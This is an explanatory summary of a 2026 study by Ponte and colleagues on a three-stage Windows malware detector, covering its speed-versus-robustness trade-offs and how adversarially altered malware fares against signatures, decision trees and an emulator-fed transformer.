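Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built a detector modelled on what antivirus companies publish about their products. Its first stage compares each file with 236 malware signatures and a list of known Windows files. Decision trees then examine the static features of any file that the first stage doesn't classify. The last stage runs a file in an emulator and passes a report of its behaviour to a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. None of the stages uses a DAE.

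The standard version emulates every file that the first two stages don't flag. This includes most benign files, so the system takes at least four seconds per file on average. A faster version emulates only the files that the decision trees can't classify confidently. It accepts a file as benign when the trees' estimated probability of malware, *p*, is at most *δ*, flags it when *p* ≥ 1 − *δ*, and emulates it otherwise. This makes the system about ten times faster. With the largest *δ* tested, about 0.037, and the later stages trained only on files that the earlier ones left undecided, it still caught about 96% of unaltered malware at a false positive rate of about 1%.

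The shortcut also helps attackers. Malware that fools the decision trees still has to pass the behaviour stage in the standard version, but it skips that stage in the faster version if the attacker gets *p* below *δ*. The faster version's transformer was also weaker, because it was trained on 3,373 behaviour reports instead of 67,611, and it stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. The faster version still had a high detection rate on ordinary malware, so that rate did not reveal either weakness.

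Ponte and colleagues tested 37 versions of the system on 700 malicious programs to which they had added content. They counted a program as having evaded detection if any attack in a group succeeded, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. The standard version was the most robust against almost every kind of attacker. Among the faster versions, those with moderate values of *δ* were the most robust.

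Signatures provided much of the protection as long as the attacker didn't know them. In the standard version, they stopped about 75% of such attacks, even when the attacker had a copy of the decision trees. The signatures stopped only about 25% once the attacker knew them and avoided content that matched them. Products often store signatures on the user's computer, where an attacker may be able to extract them.

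Attacks also slowed the detector. Added content makes files larger and their features slower to extract, and files that the first two stages cannot clearly label trigger the emulator. An attacker might be able to overload the system this way, a possibility that Ponte and colleagues leave to future work.

The measured robustness is an upper limit. Ponte and colleagues prepared their attacks against the early stages or a surrogate, then tested the altered files on the whole system, because waiting for the emulator after every change would have taken too long. They also did not attack the behaviour stage itself, for lack of reliable public tools.
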